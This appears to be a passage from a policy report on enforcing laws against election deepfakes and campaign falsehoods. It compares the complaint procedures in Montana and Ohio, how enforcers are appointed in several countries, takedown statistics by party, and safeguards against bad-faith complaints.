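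That response is dated 4 June, two days after the primary. It also shows how much work it can take to deny a complaint. Even the absence of AI would not settle the matter, because Montana's definition includes realistic fakes made with other software. Schreiber had slowed down Fitzpatrick's voice to match the words on screen, and a determined complainant could argue that this changed the impression Fitzpatrick made.

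### Ohio's complaint process

Ohio had a similar problem long before generative AI. Its law prohibited false statements about candidates in campaign materials if the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al* (Cole, 2016) describes how the law worked.

In 2010 Steven Driehaus, a member of Congress, complained to the Ohio Elections Commission about Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. It had accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he supported the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. A commission panel found probable cause to believe that the group had broken state election law, and the group sued. Driehaus lost the election and then withdrew his complaint.

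The state disputed whether the group could still sue. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 16 June 2014 that the group could, because it planned to make similar statements in later elections and had already faced a complaint. Bartel's lawyers relied on that ruling 12 years later.

Some of the strongest evidence against the law came from Ohio's own attorney general, Mike DeWine. While lawyers in his office defended the commission, he hired outside lawyers to tell the Supreme Court about his doubts. Jaffe and Smith (2014), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine*, explained how a rival could use the procedure:

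- Anyone could file a complaint simply by swearing that a statement was knowingly or recklessly false.
- If they filed it in the 90 days before a general election, a panel normally had to hold a hearing within three days.
- The panel did not have to hear evidence, and could meet without the accused person present or even notified.
- The hearing was public, and the commission had to tell the media about it.

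Probable cause is a low standard, but voters could easily take a finding of it as the state's verdict that somebody had lied. The commission's files showed that complainants dropped a great many cases after winning such a finding, once the election was over. Jaffe and Smith thought this was often the plan from the beginning. The files can't prove intent, since a losing candidate may see no point in continuing, but tactical complaints would produce the same pattern.

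The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in February 2016. Chief Judge Cole wrote that, among other problems, Ohio did not screen out frivolous complaints before the hearing and a final decision could come after the vote. The commission could make a frivolous complainant pay costs, but only after the target had gone through the hearing. Cole noted that an earlier version of the law had survived a challenge in 1991 partly because the commission then finished its investigation before announcing any finding.

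Montana's commissioner took months and announced no preliminary finding, while Ohio's panels could announce one within three days. Targets of complaints suffered under both systems. A deadline therefore helps only if officials use the time to dismiss weak complaints, and it can make things worse if they have to publish an accusation before they have finished investigating.

### Who decides, and who appoints them

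Official bias is harder to identify than a rival's complaint, because an official can favour a side by leaving its posts alone. How each country appoints its enforcers gives some indication of which side they might favour.

| Place | Who decides | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, takedowns | National Election Commission, nine members | Three each by the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice |
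| South Korea, criminal cases | Police, then prosecutors | The president appoints the heads of both |
| Singapore | Returning Officer | The prime minister |
| Brazil | TSE, seven justices | Two higher courts elect five from their own members; the president appoints two lawyers from the Supreme Federal Court's lists |
| India | Election Commission | The president, on the advice of a committee with a government majority, under a 2023 law |
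| Minnesota | Attorney general, county attorneys, and judges | Voters elect them |
| Montana | Commissioner; then county attorney or attorney general | The governor appoints the commissioner, with the state Senate's approval; voters elect the other two |

In South Korea, no single branch chooses a majority of the commission, but the commission has still been accused of bias. In December 2024, after President Yoon's short-lived declaration of martial law, it allowed a banner that called a People Power Party lawmaker an accomplice in insurrection. It rejected a reply banner from the lawmaker's side, which said opposition leader Lee Jae-myung was unacceptable, because the banner could be early campaigning. The People Power Party accused the commission of bias, and within days the commission reconsidered and allowed the second banner too.

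The case did not involve AI, but the commission had trouble deciding whether something was campaigning, a test it also applies to deepfakes. Because the test leaves so much room for judgment, two officials can reach opposite results without any partisan motive, but the losing party will still suspect partisanship.

Police officers have less protection from the government of the day. The national police belong to the interior ministry. Its minister in 2026, Yoon Ho-jung, was a Democratic Party politician who had described the deepfake ban more broadly than its text allows. Police then investigated the campaign of South Gyeongsang's governor, a member of the opposition People Power Party. The investigation alone does not indicate bias, and judges and prosecutors had a chance to check the police's work.

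Singapore concentrates the choice most, because the prime minister also leads the governing party. Critics had already objected to how ministers used POFMA, the older law on online falsehoods. Its first uses, in 2019, were against opposition politicians and a government critic. The responsible minister told parliament in January 2020 that this was a coincidence.

The deepfake ban is less open to such suspicion because an opposition candidate can make the necessary declaration as easily as a minister. But the Returning Officer still has to judge whether content is realistic, and there were no takedown orders in 2025, so there is no record of how the office treats the two sides.

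### Judges and politicians as enforcers

Brazil's judges have political patrons too, but their rulings in 2026 did not always favor those patrons. As president, Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Kassio Nunes Marques and André Mendonça to the Supreme Federal Court, from which they moved to the TSE. Nunes Marques nevertheless issued the large order against Bolsonaro's son and his allies just before the runoff, and Mendonça granted only part of the Liberal Party's request in the football case.

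Bolsonaro's supporters had long accused the electoral courts of censoring them. In April 2024 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published confidential Brazilian orders to the platform X and made the same accusation. The Supreme Federal Court replied that the documents were mostly compliance notices to platforms, not the reasoned decisions behind them. That answers the charge that judges gave no reasons, but it does little to help users who could not read them because the case was confidential.

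India's opposition objects to how election commissioners are appointed. Under a 2023 law, a committee of the prime minister, a minister the prime minister chooses and the leader of the opposition selects them, with one vote each, so the government can always win. In February 2025 the committee chose Gyanesh Kumar as chief election commissioner over the objection of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. That August Gandhi accused the commission of helping the governing party through manipulated voter rolls. Kumar replied that the commission treated every party equally and told Gandhi to make the claims under oath or apologise.

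The dispute was about voter rolls, not deepfakes, but the same commission can require platforms to act on AI-made content within three hours, too quickly for the affected party to object. A party that already distrusts the commission has little reason to accept its later explanation for such an order.

In the United States, the officials who enforce these bans are often politicians. Minnesota's attorney general and county attorneys are elected and may run for another office. A prosecutor in a county dominated by one party might gain votes by pursuing a video from the other side.

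Enforcers can also face complaints. In 2024 the Montana Democratic Party complained that Attorney General Knudsen had recruited a primary opponent to raise more money, since donors may give twice as much to a candidate with a primary challenger. The commissioner found that he had not broken campaign finance rules, according to ABC News' *Montana attorney general didn't violate campaign finance rules, elections enforcer says*. Under the deepfake law, Knudsen's office might have to decide whether to prosecute someone who had campaigned against him.

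In *United States v. Alvarez*, a Supreme Court case about a false claim to a medal, Justice Stephen Breyer warned that laws against political lies carry a high risk of selective prosecution. American critics of deepfake bans often cite his warning. But there is no published pattern of partisan prosecutions under these bans to test it against, partly because there have been so few prosecutions of any kind.

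### Counting orders by party

Figures broken down by party could help settle accusations of bias, but official sources seldom publish them. The South Korean and Indian commissions and the TSE all report totals without separating them by party.

X provided a small exception in April 2024, when it disclosed that India's election commission had ordered it to withhold four posts. It said it disagreed with the orders and asked the commission to publish all its takedown orders. Two of the posts came from politicians in the governing alliance, one from the opposition Aam Aadmi Party and one from the YSR Congress, which belonged to neither main alliance. Four posts are far too few to reveal a bias unless it was extreme, so their apparent balance is weak evidence that the commission was impartial.

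If two equally active parties broke the law equally often and an authority treated them alike, 20 orders would still split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about 26% of the time by chance. With 200 orders, a split of 130 to 70 or more uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. South Korea's 10,000 requests per election would be enough to detect even a slight imbalance.

An imbalance wouldn't prove bias, because one party's supporters may really post more fakes. It is more informative to compare how often complaints succeed.

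| | Complaints | Orders | Share that led to an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against party A | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Against party B | 80 | 40 | 50% |

In this invented example, party A received more orders, but complaints against party B were more likely to succeed. Either officials were harsher on party B or its opponents filed better complaints, and an outsider could find out which only by reading the posts. Researchers could attempt this with Brazil's published rulings. In South Korea, they would need the commission to release the requests with the names of ordinary users removed.

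### Safeguards against misuse

Limiting who may complain is the simplest protection and can stop strangers from complaining in bulk. It would not have helped Bartel, because two of the three complaints came from the candidates in the pictures. Candidates have the best evidence of what they did, but they also have the strongest motive to silence a critic. Singapore counters that motive by punishing candidates who make false declarations.

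Penalties for bad-faith complaints work best when the complaint depends on a fact the complainant knows. A candidate, for example, knows whether they gave a speech. Carlson could not have known whether a dictionary definition of satire would cover an oversized button, so it would have been unfair to punish her for guessing wrong. Montana's deepfake law has no penalty for bad-faith complaints. In private lawsuits it favours the accuser, because a candidate who wins recovers legal fees but the law makes no such provision for a defendant who wins.

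Early dismissal would have helped Bartel most. During its five-day check, the commissioner's office needs only to consider also whether the material is obviously exempt even if everything in the complaint is true. The office can already move quickly. In 2022, Montana's secretary of state accused three advocacy groups of breaking a voter registration law, and the commissioner at the time dismissed the complaints as "frivolous" the following week (Ambarian, *Montana Commissioner of Political Practices denies Secretary of State's campaign complaints*).

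If officials dismiss complaints quickly, they will sometimes throw out a good one. In Montana a candidate could still sue, and the court would have to give the case priority. The candidate would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, whereas the act sets no standard of proof for the commissioner's finding. A judge would also decide whether to impose a penalty, which makes a lawsuit safer for the speaker than a complaint to the commissioner. But a wealthy campaign can still use a lawsuit to exhaust a poorer opponent.

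Having judges decide protects speakers mainly because judges must give reasons that someone can appeal. The process is still political, since politicians help choose the judges and Brazil's parties file hundreds of petitions against each other. Because judges can rule only on the cases brought to them, an impartial court may still issue more orders against one party if the other has better lawyers.

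Publishing decisions does more to expose selective officials than opportunistic rivals. Montana publishes each complaint with the response and the result, so anyone can compare how the commissioner treated similar mailers. But publishing the accusation first gives the complainant publicity. An authority could hold back the complaint until it had checked for obvious exemptions, then release everything together. For an authority that sends hundreds of requests a day, a searchable list showing the post, the rule and the party concerned would take more work than publishing totals, but it would let people compare cases.

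An expiry date gives legislators a reason to review the record of complaints and enforcement. The short-lived Massachusetts law had one, but Montana's does not. A majority that benefits from a biased law can still renew it, and a law that lasts for a single election may expire before anyone has enforced it. A law that lasted two or three elections would produce more evidence, if the legislature required officials to record it from the start.
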